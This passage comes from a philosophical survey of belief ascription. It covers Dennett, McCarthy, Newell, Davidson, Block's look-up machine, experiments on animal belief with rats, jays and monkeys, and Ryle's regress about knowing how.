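| Frame | Noise | Wrong dots, on average | Bits to list them |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 9 | 73 |
| B | 10% | 90 | 422 |
| A and C | 25% | 225 | 730 |
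| E | 33% | 297 | 823 |
| F | 50% | 450 | 900 |

Describing the bars themselves takes a few more bits, so in frame F the supposedly shorter description is slightly longer than the full record. The same program produced F and the other frames, but F looks like pure noise, and Dennett was reluctant to say that it contains a pattern nobody could discern. The savings in the middle rows also require an efficient code. Someone who listed the wrong dots in frame A by number would need ten bits for each, or 2,250 bits in all, and might conclude that the frame had no pattern, even though anyone can see five bars in it.

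People often don't care which dots are wrong, so they can describe frame A briefly as "bars, with 25 per cent noise". Someone who uses this description to bet on the next dot will be right three times out of four. Dennett thought we use beliefs to predict people in this way. He imagined Jones, who bets on the bars in frame E and expects to lose a third of the time, and Brown, who has found a complicated rule that predicts most of the noise and loses only 5 per cent of his bets. Brown says Jones' pattern is mere appearance. Jones replies that he is getting just as rich with less work, and that he would be broke if his pattern were an illusion. Dennett sided with neither because he thought both patterns were real. He contrasted them with astrologers' patterns, which have made money only for people who sold them to others.

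In the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, each square of a grid is on or off. At each tick, a square becomes on if exactly three of its eight neighbours were on, stays as it was if exactly two were, and is off otherwise. The whole grid is visible, and anyone can predict it perfectly by applying the rule. A computer built from these squares could in principle play chess against itself, which brings the example closer to belief. By one estimate that Dennett quotes, a self-reproducing machine that includes a general-purpose computer would need about ten trillion squares and a screen three kilometres across to display it. To learn White's next move, an observer who knew only the rule would have to update trillions of squares through hundreds of thousands of ticks. An observer who saw that the computer was playing chess could make a good guess in her head. The first observer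 would get the physics right but miss a pattern that exists in the grid.

McCarthy had used the same game in 1979 to argue that even a perfect physicist might need to ascribe beliefs. He imagined robots made of Life squares that know the game's rule and how their world began. They could simulate its history, but always more slowly than it happened. No robot could have a general method for predicting events before they happened, because someone could build a robot that used the method to predict its own next action and then did something else. McCarthy claimed that to compete or cooperate with its neighbours, a robot would therefore have to assume that they will do what they believe will achieve their goals. He admitted that he had no idea how to prove this.

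Fodor would say that the pattern in Nora's behaviour needs an explanation, and that the best one is a tidy set of sentences in her head, partly obscured by tiredness and distraction. Dennett's frames have this sort of explanation, because his program printed perfect bars and then added noise to them. He therefore made more frames in nearly the opposite way, starting with black dots scattered around five centres, thickly near the middle and thinly further out. He then repeatedly picked three dots in a column and gave all three the colour of the majority. This sharpened the blurs into something like bars, although no step had printed ten black dots and then ten white ones. Dennett suggested that language sharpens belief in a similar way. What goes on in Nora's brain may have no sharp edges, but she has to express it in separate words, which make it look as though she has a separate belief for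 each sentence. Fodor may still be right, but Dennett's argument shows that the success of our predictions is not enough to prove it.

### McCarthy's conditions

Dennett mainly addressed whether one may ascribe beliefs to machines at all, while McCarthy wanted criteria for deciding which beliefs to ascribe to which machine. He considered an ascription legitimate when it expresses the same information about a machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand how the machine is built or what it will do, or repair or improve it.

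McCarthy's thermostat turns the heating off when the room is a degree above the chosen temperature, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise leaves it alone. He assigned one of the thermostat's three beliefs to each of these conditions, and gave it the goal that the room should be OK. In his account, it has no beliefs about whether the heating is on or who won the battle of Waterloo, and it does not believe that it has beliefs. McCarthy thought the ascription was legitimate but hardly useful, since people can understand thermostats without it. He admitted that he made it partly to provoke people who regarded such talk as sloppy.

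To say what makes an ascription a good one, he wrote B(s, p) for the claim that a machine in state s believes the sentence p. He doubted that anyone could define B once and for all, so he gave criteria for judging any B that someone proposes:

- The machine's beliefs should include the more obvious consequences of its other beliefs, and be as consistent as possible.
- They should change for good reasons, such as an observation, an inference or a message, and not too quickly.
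- The machine should mostly do what it believes will achieve its goals.
- What it asserts should be among its beliefs, unless it has a goal that involves lying.
- The ascription should use as few beliefs as will account for the behaviour.

By the last criterion, stones have no beliefs, since a stone does nothing that a belief would help explain. Complexity alone is not enough for a machine to have beliefs. McCarthy found it hard to ascribe beliefs to cars, although they are much more complex than thermostats.

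Ascribing beliefs to machines becomes useful when something goes wrong. When it was once too hot upstairs in McCarthy's house, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat that the water was cold. Neither thermostat was mistaken. A controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water and "couldn't", because a valve was stuck. He said much the same of time-sharing systems, which let many people use one computer. If such a system refuses to run a user's program, perhaps it believes that the user has used up his quota or has just had his turn. A programmer can often test these guesses without knowing much about how the system works.

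The philosopher John Searle was not persuaded by McCarthy's claim that thermostats have beliefs. In a passage that Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints, he called it his favourite exaggerated claim about computers and said he admired McCarthy's courage. A theory on which thermostats have beliefs can naturally seem to be about something other than belief.

McCarthy can reply that he ascribed very little to the thermostat. He did not think it understood the concept "too cold", because the words in "The room is too cold" come from our language, not from the thermostat. But this raises the question of why we should call its state a belief about a room, since the same state would concern water if a plumber connected the device to a water tank.

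In "True Believers", Dennett noted that one could describe a lectern as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there, and it would behave as predicted. He dismissed this case because we learn nothing new about the lectern from the description. Ascribing beliefs to a thermostat is slightly more informative, and he imagined improving one so that it could see people shivering, hear them complain, and work out that a house in Winnipeg in December is probably cold. The more it could do, the fewer other things its states could be about, until only a description in terms of rooms, people and winter would fit. Dennett thought there was no moment at which the thermostat suddenly acquired real beliefs.

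This seems to me a good reply for anyone who can accept that belief comes in degrees.

Dennett's view will not satisfy someone who, like Searle, thinks an ordinary thermostat has no beliefs at all. Yet Dennett can agree with that person on nearly every practical question, such as whether to call an electrician when the thermostat breaks.

### The knowledge level

Allen Newell, like McCarthy a founder of artificial intelligence, proposed in *The Knowledge Level* (1982) that the intentional stance corresponds to a level of organisation in computers. Engineers can describe a computer as electrical circuits, as logical operations on ones and zeros, or as a program that works on symbols. Newell added a level above the program, at which the system is an agent with a body, goals and knowledge. He said that philosophers would call most of this knowledge "belief", because he did not require it to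 be certain or even true.

Under what Newell called the principle of rationality, if the agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. He defined knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to the agent so that this principle yields its behaviour. Newell saw that this resembled Dennett's view, but he thought that Dennett, in the work he had read, made the stances depend on the observer, whereas Newell took the knowledge level to be as real as the circuits. Nine years later, in *Real Patterns*, Dennett moved closer to Newell's position.

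Newell admitted that the knowledge level leaves a lot out. In Frank Stockton's story "The Lady, or the Tiger?", a princess knows which of two doors hides a tiger and which hides a beautiful rival whom her lover would have to marry. She signals to him which door to open. An observer could know everything she knows and wants and still not know which door she chose. To predict her choice, the observer would have to go down a level and find out how she settled the conflict between her desires.

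The principle also ascribes too much knowledge to agents. If Nora knows the axioms of arithmetic, then at the knowledge level she knows every theorem that follows from them, including those no mathematician has proved. Newell replied that the knowledge level is an approximation. It can reliably predict that people who know arithmetic can add up a column of figures, or that a man can find his own bedroom, but not whether he will remember a telephone number he has just looked up. This is a fair description of its uses, but if having a belief is just being ascribed it by the approximation, it is unclear what makes it true that Nora does not believe the unproved theorems. The obvious answer is that she cannot work them out in the time she has, but what she can work out depends on how her mind works.

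### One umbrella, two explanations

Newell's principle needs both knowledge and goals, and an observer sees neither. Suppose Nora takes an umbrella to work, and carrying it is 5 units of trouble for her. Perhaps she thinks the chance of rain is 0.6 and getting wet would be 10 units of trouble. Leaving the umbrella behind would then mean 0.6 × 10 = 6 units on average, which is more than 5, so she takes it. But perhaps she thinks the chance of rain is only 0.2 and getting wet would be 30 units of trouble, because she is wearing suede shoes. The average is again 0.2 × 30 = 6. Giving her a heavier umbrella would not show which explanation is right, because under both she leaves it at home once carrying it is more than 6 units of trouble.

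The observer could offer her a bet that pays a prize worth 10 if it rains. If she thinks the chance is 0.6, she should give up to 6 for it, and if she thinks it is 0.2, only up to 2. This is essentially Ramsey's method, and it works if the prize is worth the same to her whether or not it rains. Someone determined to defend the figure of 0.2 can deny that. He can say that, compared with the first explanation, everything matters three times as much to Nora when it rains and half as much when it is dry. The prize is then worth 30 to her in the rain, and 0.2 × 30 is 6. Carrying the umbrella costs her 15 in the rain and 2.5 in the dry, which averages 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 5, as before. In general, if an action is worth u to her in the rain and v in the dry on the first explanation, then

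0.6u + 0.4v = 0.2(3u) + 0.8(0.5v).

The two explanations therefore agree about every choice she could ever make between actions whose results depend on the rain.

Nobody would take the second explanation seriously, but we rule it out by our assumptions about Nora rather than by her behaviour. We assume that the weather does not affect how much she values a prize unless there is a reason it should. If she has read a forecast that gives a 60 per cent chance of rain, we assume that she believes the chance is close to that. We also assume that she wants roughly what other people want and usually acts on what she believes. A liberal dispositionalist can add that if she thought the chance of rain was 20 per cent, she would be a little surprised if it rained.

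### Interpreting a stranger

The simplest way to find out what Nora thinks about the rain is to ask her, but her answer helps only if we know what her words mean. In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), Donald Davidson asked how anyone could learn this from scratch. He was extending W. V. Quine's thought experiment about a linguist who has to translate an unknown language without a dictionary or interpreter.

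Suppose the stranger, Kurt, speaks German and the interpreter does not. She notices that Kurt accepts "Es regnet" as true on Saturday, when it is raining near him, and rejects it on Sunday, when it is dry. Davidson thought that an interpreter could often tell that a speaker holds a sentence true before she knows what it means. But Kurt holds "Es regnet" true because of both what it means and what he believes about the weather. He would respond the same way if the sentence meant that it is dry and he were wrong about the weather every day. The interpreter therefore has to work out his beliefs and meanings together, just as Nora's observer has to work out her probabilities and costs together.

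Davidson's solution was the principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that Kurt's beliefs are mostly true by her own standards and mostly coherent. She then has good reason to conclude that "Es regnet" is true when spoken if and only if it is raining near the speaker at that time. Once she has interpreted many sentences this way, she can begin to identify mistakes. If Kurt says "Es regnet" when a neighbour's sprinkler is wetting the window, she can conclude that he has a false belief about the rain, because a mistake is more likely than a change in what the words mean.

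Under the principle of charity, an interpreter sometimes reinterprets a speaker's words rather than ascribing a false belief to him. In another of Davidson's examples, two people watch a ketch sail by, and one of them says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls are both two-masted sailing boats, but they differ in where the smaller mast stands. The speaker may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl. But if his eyes are good and he has a clear view, he more likely uses the word "yawl" for what his friend calls a ketch.

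Davidson thought that an interpreter has to be charitable, which means taking a speaker to be right about most things. If she took him to be wrong about nearly everything, she would have no reason to think that his beliefs were about rain, for example, or that he had any beliefs. Even so, charity may make people out to be wiser than they are. A man brought up to fear black cats probably fears them for a silly reason, and an interpreter who ascribes a sensible one to him has misunderstood him. Richard Grandy suggested in 1973 that the interpreter should instead ascribe beliefs and desires that are related to each other and to the world as similarly as possible to the way her own are. She can then ascribe the mistakes she would expect to make in the speaker's place. On either principle, what the speaker believes depends on the interpreter's own standard.

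Two good interpreters might still disagree about what someone believes. Davidson thought this harmless, like measuring the same temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius. Dennett rejected the comparison because people can convert one scale into the other, and the two never yield different predictions. He imagined two people, Brown and Jones, interpreting the beliefs of a woman called Ella. They agree about most things, but Brown expects her to kill herself one day and Jones does not. Dennett argued that her suicide would not prove Brown had been right about her all along. Brown may have been wrong about other things, such as whether she would order the steak or the lobster, and over the years both may have predicted her equally well. He concluded that there might be no deeper fact about which of them had described her real beliefs.

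This is hard to accept about something so serious. Dennett allowed that a close look at Ella's brain just before the event would have favoured Brown's prediction, but said that anyone who looked would have left the intentional stance. A representationalist will think that one should leave it in such a case.

### Block's look-up machine

In the Turing Test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), considered the view that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone says. By "intelligent" he meant something like having thought or reason, rather than being clever. He chose "capacity" over "disposition" so that a paralysed person, or someone who pretends to be stupid, would still count as intelligent.

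He then described a machine with that capacity. Only finitely many conversations are short enough to type in an hour. A very large team lists all those in which one party's remarks are sensible, perhaps by asking each time what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The judge types a sentence. The machine finds the conversations on its list that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and prints its fourth, and so on. Block concluded that the machine would talk as sensibly as Aunt Bertha but have "the intelligence of a toaster".

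He was attacking a definition of intelligence, but the example is also a problem for Dennett's account of belief. Even if the judge had only 100 things to say at each of 20 turns, the team's list would have to cover 100²⁰ = 10⁴⁰ conversations. "It says what Aunt Bertha would say" is a far shorter description and predicts the machine very well, so by the standard of *Real Patterns*, the machine seems to have her beliefs.

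One reply is that nobody could build Block's look-up machine, because the Earth doesn't contain enough matter to store its list. This is a good reason to think that the people we talk to aren't look-up machines. But Block was arguing about what intelligence is, and a definition that counts an unintelligent machine as intelligent is wrong even if nobody could build the machine.

Block thought that if engineers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, as a child's is, however much the parents did to produce it. But he thought the intelligence shown by the look-up machine belonged to its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, someone on the team thought of that pun in reply to that very conversation. Block compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and whose play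 seems brilliant only to people who don't know how he does it.

In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Hanoch Ben-Yami agreed that Block's machine is not intelligent but attributed this to its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. He compared it to a man who woos a woman with romantic lines someone else whispers to him. On this view, the man is not really talking to her, so Block has not described two systems that behave alike. The comparison is apt, but it seems to support Block's argument, because the woman cannot discover the trick from anything the man says and has to find the person whispering.

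An interpretationist can reply that believers do much more than converse. The machine cannot look out of the window, and it cannot respond sensibly if the judge mentions this morning's news. Block answered that the machine could imitate a castaway who has heard no news for twenty-five years. He also argued that the method would work for a robot. If the robot's eyes produced pictures made of finitely many dots, there would be only finitely many possible sequences of pictures in an hour, and the team could list a sensible action for each.

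It seems better to concede that how a system produces its behaviour can matter. Even so, Block did not require believers to be like us inside. He imagined Martians whose films we enjoy but whose minds work quite differently from ours, and he thought it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He required only that their replies not come from a list that someone else had thought out in advance. An interpreter can therefore still ascribe beliefs to Martians without knowing how they think, as long as she has reason to believe that they work out their own replies.

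## Whether animals without language have beliefs (1972 to the present)

Unlike Block's Martians, a dog cannot answer questions, so anyone who wants to know what it believes must go by what it does. The American philosopher Norman Malcolm thought that this was often enough. In "Thoughtless Brutes" (1972), he described a dog chasing the neighbour's cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and disappears up a maple. The dog doesn't see this, so it rears up against the oak, paws at the trunk and barks into the branches. People watching from a window would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and Malcolm held that they would be justified.

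The dog's mistake matters to the example because, with no cat in the oak to explain the barking, it is natural to explain the barking by how the dog takes things to be.

### The oldest tree in sight

In "Rational Animals" (1982), Davidson asked what exactly the dog is supposed to believe. If the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, then a cat that went up the oak went up the oldest tree in sight. A man could still believe that the cat went up the oak without believing that it went up the oldest tree in sight, because he might never have compared the trees' ages. Philosophers usually treat this sort of difference as a mark of belief, but it is hard to make sense of asking which of the two the dog believes.

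Malcolm could say that the dog believes, of that particular tree, that the cat went up it, and leave open how the dog thinks of the tree. Davidson replied that the dog must still think of it in some way. To think of it as a tree, the dog would need many general beliefs, such as that trees grow, need water and can burn. He did not think there was a fixed list of required beliefs, but without any of them he saw no reason to say that the dog's belief was about a tree.

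Some philosophers have answered that dogs know a good deal about trees, including how they smell and how to mark territory with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with what most people know about boron. Someone with no chemistry can believe that boron is an element while knowing almost nothing else about it. Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, argues that animals can have reasons for acting that they can use only in one setting, such as their social life. She agrees that such reasons must be coherent and that the animal must be able to make mistakes, but denies that this requires the animal to infer freely from one subject to another. On her view, what a dog takes to be true about cats and trees might guide it in a chase but in nothing else.

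Davidson thought these considerations showed only that there probably can't be much thought without language. He granted that people explain and predict what dogs do by ascribing beliefs to them, and usually have no better method, but he did not think this showed that dogs have beliefs. Someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might explain a missile's path by supposing that it wanted to destroy an aeroplane. He might be justified in supposing this if he had no better explanation, but he would still be wrong.

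### The argument from surprise

Davidson therefore needed to say what language provides that belief requires. His argument has two main steps. The first is that a creature must have the concept of belief in order to believe anything, and the second is that it must have language in order to have that concept. In more detail, it runs as follows:

1. A creature with any beliefs has many.
2. A creature with many beliefs can be surprised by some things.
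3. To be surprised is to realise that something one believed was false, which is a belief about a belief.
4. So a creature with any beliefs has the concept of belief.
5. To have the concept of belief is to understand that how things are may differ from how one takes them to be.
6. A creature can come to understand this only by communicating with others in a language.
7. So a creature without language has no beliefs.

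He illustrated the third premise with a coin. If he believes there is a coin in his pocket, then empties the pocket and finds none, he loses the belief. To be surprised, he must also notice the contrast between what he believed and what he now believes. Surprise requires beliefs, though something without them could still be startled.

The second and third premises are hard to defend together. It is plausible that a believer must be able to change its mind when things turn out differently. A dog that noses its empty bowl, stops, and searches the kitchen may have done that, but it does not follow that the dog has compared its old belief with its new one. If "surprise" means only being startled and searching, the third premise is doubtful. If it means noticing that one was wrong, a sceptic about the argument can deny that every believer is capable of it. Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*,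 still held that a thinker must have the concept of a mistake by its own standards. This states the requirement more clearly, but someone who thinks dogs have beliefs can still ask why making mistakes and correcting them is not enough.

Young children are also a difficulty for the first step. Many developmental psychologists have concluded that children do not understand that beliefs can be false until they are at least three. If so, the argument implies that two-year-olds believe nothing, although many of them talk. Other psychologists think that much younger children have some grasp of false belief. In that case the argument would not imply that two-year-olds believe nothing, but the younger the children are, the harder it is to maintain that they get the concept of belief from language. According to *awareness of belief*, Dennett thought one could be aware of other people's beliefs without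 having any concepts, by being sensitive to those beliefs in practice, as a creature is when it sets out to deceive.

Davidson admitted that he did not know how to prove the sixth premise and offered an analogy instead. Someone bolted to the ground could tell the direction of many objects but not their distance. To work out the distance, he would need to sight them from a second position. Similarly, two creatures who respond to the same object and talk to each other about it have two positions on it, and this gives each of them the idea of how the object really is.

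Davidson's analogy may prove less than he wanted, since a person who is free to move can take both sightings himself. Donald Weiss had imagined a creature in roughly this position. Arthur, a "superdog" from another planet, hatches on Earth and grows up alone, without language, while people watch him through one-way mirrors. He heats a piece of metal and tries to hammer it into shape, but it is no softer than before. He paces, sits still for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Davidson agreed that if Arthur was surprised, he had reflective thoughts, but warned that Weiss' description of the scene took this for granted. Many people would still describe it as Weiss did, and if the sixth premise is true, they are wrong about any such creature, however it behaves.

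### What Fido believes about the bone

Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, began with the best case on each side. A man sees his wife put beer in the refrigerator. Hours later, while eating salty potato chips, he goes and gets one. Nobody can plausibly explain this without mentioning what he believed and wanted. The same is true of a dog that sees someone put away a bone and later goes to get it. Since dogs and people are closely related, it would be remarkable if beliefs helped explain what people do but not what dogs do.

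On the other side, suppose that Fido watches his master bury a meaty bone and later paws at the spot. Fido has no idea what bones do in a body. He would take no interest in the bones of the middle ear, and he could not tell a real bone from a plastic one covered in flavoured soy. We would not say that a person this ignorant about bones believed there was a bone in the yard.

David Armstrong had suggested that a dog has its own concepts, which pick out roughly the same things as ours, and that animal psychologists might eventually discover exactly what it believes. Stich argued that after years of work, they might have a complete list of the shapes, textures and molecules that set off Fido's response to bones. But Fido could not believe that an object with those properties is in front of him, because that would require knowing geometry and chemistry. We would know what he responds to but be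 no better able to say what he believes. In Stich's view, we can state the content of someone's belief only if they share a large part of our beliefs about the subject.

Stich thought the ordinary concept of belief was not precise enough to settle whether animals like Fido have beliefs, and he ended by paraphrasing his young son: "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't." People ordinarily expect a belief to interact with perceptions and desires in certain ways, and they also expect to be able to say what it is a belief about. Fido meets only the first expectation. If the second were essential, a future scientist whose theories were radically unlike ours would have no beliefs either, and who counted as a believer would depend on how much they resembled us, which is no use to psychology. If it were not essential, there would be beliefs that we could not call true or false.

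The second option seems easier to accept than he supposed. The people at Malcolm's window cannot say how the dog thinks of oaks or cats, yet they can tell that the dog is mistaken, because the animal it is after is up a different tree. Fido is likewise wrong if someone has moved the bone. An English sentence may capture a dog's belief well enough for us to tell when the belief is true, without capturing everything about how the dog thinks. If content depends on a wide network of other beliefs, the beliefs we ascribe to each other are also only approximations.

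### Rats, pellets and habits

The people at the window may still be wrong about the dog. Perhaps it simply barks up the nearest tree whenever it loses sight of a cat. In *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, Bennett (1990) says that nobody can interpret a single episode, and that one has to study an animal's responses to whole classes of sensory input. In *How to read minds in behavior*, Bennett (1991) adds that an observer has to work out an animal's beliefs and desires together, just as the person who saw Nora take her umbrella had to work out hers.

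In 1990, the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed testing for belief and desire together. On their criteria, an action shows both if it depends on what the animal has learned about the action's effects and on how much it now values those effects. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995), they defended this approach against the objection that no experiment can test a belief in isolation. They agreed that an animal might fail a test because the experimenter had changed the wrong thing. But they thought people so readily see beliefs everywhere, even in sunflowers that turn to the light, that someone must say when an explanation by beliefs is not acceptable.

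Dickinson had already run a test of the second kind with Christopher Adams in 1981. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one sort of food pellet, and gave them another sort whether or not they pressed it. After the rats had eaten one of the two sorts, the researchers injected them with lithium chloride to make them ill. One group came to dislike the pellets it had worked for, and the other came to dislike the free ones. Finally, the researchers let the rats press the lever again, but gave them no pellets.

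The rats that had developed an aversion to the pellets they had worked for pressed less than the others. They could not have learned during the test that pressing produced something unpleasant, because it produced nothing. They seem to have combined two things they had learned on separate occasions: that pressing produced these pellets and that these pellets were bad. If the earlier rewards had only strengthened a tendency to press at the sight of the lever, the two groups should have pressed equally. Illness alone can't explain the difference, since both groups had been ill.

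The comparison is also evidence about the content of the rats' beliefs. Both groups had developed an aversion to a type of pellet, so their pressing must have been guided by something about the particular type the lever produced, not just about food. An experimenter can narrow down what a rat believes in this way without finding an English sentence that matches it exactly, which partly answers Stich.

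Adams reported in 1982 that the result depends on how long the rats have trained. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed the lever less once they disliked the pellets, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing at about the usual rate for pellets they would no longer eat. Psychologists call this a habit, because the sight of the lever now prompts the pressing whether or not the rat wants the result. The overtrained rats may still have known what the lever did, but their pressing no longer depended on that knowledge. It is less clear that people change in the same way. In a four-laboratory study published in 2022, Eva Pool and colleagues varied how long people practised an action and found no overall effect of practice on habit.

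Heyes and Dickinson described a case in which a simple version of the test would mislead. Dickinson and G. R. Dawson found in the late 1980s that rats trained to work for sugar water while hungry changed how hard they worked when thirsty instead only if they had previously had sugar water and food pellets while thirsty. An experimenter might expect the change even without that experience. Apparently, a rat has to learn what sugar water is worth to it when thirsty before its thirst can affect what it does to get some.

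A pigeon can fail the test more thoroughly. It learns that a visual signal comes before food, and begins to peck at the signal. The experimenter then cancels the food whenever the pigeon pecks. If the pigeon pecked because it believed pecking brought food, it should learn to stop. It does stop, but only for a while. When it isn't pecking, the food returns, so the signal predicts food again and the pigeon resumes pecking. One pigeon went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

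Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff had objected that an animal might get food often enough under such an arrangement to keep its false belief, citing chicks that still obtained food about 30 per cent of the time. Heyes and Dickinson replied that the pigeon resumes pecking because not pecking has brought it food, which makes no sense if it is acting on a belief about what pecking does. This reply is persuasive about the pecking, but the bird could still believe that the signal means food and be unable to stop pecking at it. Heyes and Dickinson asked how anyone could distinguish that from a reaction that involved no belief.

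### Old worms and empty cups

In 1998, Dickinson and Nicola Clayton published a study of scrub-jays, American birds that hide food and come back for it. The jays hid wax worms, which they prefer, and peanuts in different parts of sand-filled trays. They hid one food 120 hours before the other and searched four hours after hiding the second. Some jays had learned that worms were good after four hours but had rotted after 124. For a second group, the experimenters had always replaced the old worms with fresh ones. In the tests, the experimenters removed all the food and replaced the sand so that the birds could not search by smell.

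The first group looked mainly for worms if they had hidden them recently, and otherwise mainly for peanuts. The second group looked for worms in both cases, so the first group had not simply forgotten where the old worms were. Clayton and Dickinson concluded that the jays remembered what they had hidden, where, and how long ago. Another explanation is that memories fade with time and the jays had learned to avoid worms they remembered only faintly, in which case they would not need to know when they had hidden anything. Even then, each bird was using a record of which food was where, and how it used that record depended on what it had learned about worms.

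Researchers have also studied whether animals reason by exclusion. In an ancient story, a hunting dog comes to a place where three roads meet, sniffs two of them without finding the scent, and runs down the third without sniffing. Experimenters test for such reasoning by hiding food in one of two cups, A or B, and showing the animal that A is empty. Apes and several other animals often choose B. They may have reasoned that the food is in A or B, and not in A, so it is in B, or they may merely avoid cups they have seen to be empty.

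A version with four cups can separate these explanations. The experimenter hides one piece of food in the first pair of cups and another in the second pair, then shows that one cup in the first pair is empty. The other cup in that pair must contain food, while each cup in the second pair has a 50% chance of containing it. An animal that only avoids the empty cup should choose the certain one a third of the time, and one that draws the inference should nearly always choose it. Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey found in 2016 that children of three and over favoured the certain cup, but children of two and a half did not. Irene Pepperberg and colleagues reported in 2019 that Griffin, a grey parrot, succeeded, although he had learned to use English words and so is not a clear case of an animal without language. In 2021, Stephen Ferrigno and colleagues reported that monkeys could make the whole inference.

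The monkeys may have done so without anything like the words "or" and "not". Michael Rescorla argued in 2009 that the dog in the story could succeed by attaching probabilities to places on a mental map. In the four-cup test, each cup starts with a probability of ½. When the first cup is found empty, the probabilities become 0, 1, ½ and ½, and the animal only has to choose the cup with the highest. This explanation fits Sellars's view, which allowed animals map-like states but nothing that works like "not". Whether the monkeys have beliefs depends less on which explanation is right, since on both they take the food to be in a cup they have not seen into.

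Representationalists have the most to gain from these experiments. A rat that stops pressing seems to have stored something about the lever and combined it with something it learned later, much as Nora combines the time of her train with an invitation to stay. Starzak and Newen report in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals* that many defenders of a language of thought think their view allows for animal belief. The rat's behaviour does not show, however, whether it has stored a sentence. For a dispositionalist, the belief partly consists in what the rat is ready to do when its desires change, and the devaluation test examines this. Dennett's interpreter can ascribe a belief to the briefly trained rat because the ascription predicts that it will stop pressing, but should drop the ascription for the pigeon because it fails to predict the pigeon's pecking.

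Davidson could accept all these results. He had already allowed that animals without language discriminate, learn and generalise, and none of the experiments shows an animal realising that it was wrong. The results don't affect Brandom's account either, since they don't show rats giving reasons for what they do. But if the rats have no beliefs, psychologists still need a word for what the briefly trained rats acted on and the overtrained ones did not. It was about a particular lever and pellet, and it affected what the rats did only in combination with what they wanted. It was also false during the final test, since the lever no longer produced anything.

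## Whether knowing how is a kind of knowing that (1946 to the present)

Ryle distinguished habits, which people carry out automatically, from skills, which require attention to the task and the conditions. An overtrained rat presses its lever out of habit, whether or not it still wants the reward. Nora can cycle to the station with as little thought, but she slows down on wet leaves and steers round a new pothole. If her knowledge of how to ride a bicycle does not consist of beliefs about riding, then a person, a dog or a machine can do something skilfully without having any beliefs about how to do it.

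Ryle raised the question in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, his presidential address to the Aristotelian Society for 1945–46. He argued against what he later called the "intellectualist legend", the view that knowing how to do something amounts to knowing that certain things are so. Philosophers now call this view intellectualism.

### Ryle's regress

Philosophers disagree about how to reconstruct Ryle's main argument. One version, based on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, runs as follows:

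1. Anyone who does something intelligently uses her knowledge of how to do it.
2. Knowing how to do something consists in knowing that something is so.
3. To use her knowledge that something is so, a person must first consider it.
4. Considering something is itself an act, and it can guide her well only if she does it intelligently.
5. So before she does anything intelligently, she must intelligently consider something, and before that she must intelligently consider something else, and so on without end.
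6. Nobody can complete an endless series of acts, so nobody ever does anything intelligently.

People do some things intelligently, so at least one premise is false, and Ryle rejected the second. Suppose Nora starts to topple to the left, and the rule for staying upright is to steer towards the side you are falling to. She has to think of this rule, and not the one about braking, at the right moment. She could do that well or badly, so she would need a second rule about when to consult the first, and she would fall before she could use both. *Acting automatically* (Hertzberg 2023) makes the same point about printed instructions, which help only people who already know how to follow them, for example how to use a screwdriver.

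Ryle also adapted a puzzle from Lewis Carroll. A pupil accepts that the last train leaves at 11:40, and that if it does, Nora cannot stay until midnight, but fails to see that Nora cannot stay until midnight. His teacher adds a third premise, that if the first two are true, so is the conclusion. The pupil accepts this too but still does not see the conclusion, and a fourth premise would not help. Ryle concluded that knowing a rule of inference is being able to use it, not having an extra piece of information. Fodor and Pylyshyn could agree, since they allowed that a thinking machine's rules could be built into it without being stored as sentences.

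In 1975, the American philosopher Carl Ginet denied the third premise. He argued that when he leaves a room, he acts on his knowledge that turning the knob and pushing will open the door, but does so automatically, without formulating that thought or any other. Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, replied that people may consider propositions without being aware of it, and that Ryle's argument doesn't require such awareness. Noë is right that Ginet could not settle the matter by noticing what went through his mind. But the regress requires people to consider a proposition every time they use their knowledge, and there seems to be little reason to believe that they do.

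Ryle's defenders can replace the third premise with a weaker one, that a person who uses a piece of knowledge must know how to use it, but this premise also threatens Ryle's own view. If Nora needs to know how to use her knowledge of the traffic rules, she presumably also needs to know how to use her knowledge of how to ride, and the regress starts again, even if knowing how to ride isn't knowledge of a proposition.

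Brian Weatherson revived the regress argument in 2017 with acts that people perform intelligently but not on purpose. A driver who is reversing may remember to check her blind spot. It was intelligent of her to use that knowledge at that moment, so she seems to have needed to know how to do so. An intellectualist can answer that her remembering is evidence that she knows how to drive, but that no further knowledge guided it. This answer stops the regress, but the intellectualist then concedes that a person can think of the right thing at the right time without consulting anything.

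Ryle may not have wanted to show more than that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*, when he said that knowing how comes before knowing that, he used "knowing that" to mean considering recipes and other instructions to guide one's actions. The regress is a good argument against the idea that every skilled person works from instructions, but it does not rule out that Nora knows facts about riding and acts on them without considering them.

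### Knowing a way to do it

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended such a view in *Knowing How* (2001). On their analysis, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if and only if there is some way *w* such that

- Hannah knows that *w* is a way for her to ride a bicycle, and
- she thinks of *w* under a "practical mode of presentation".

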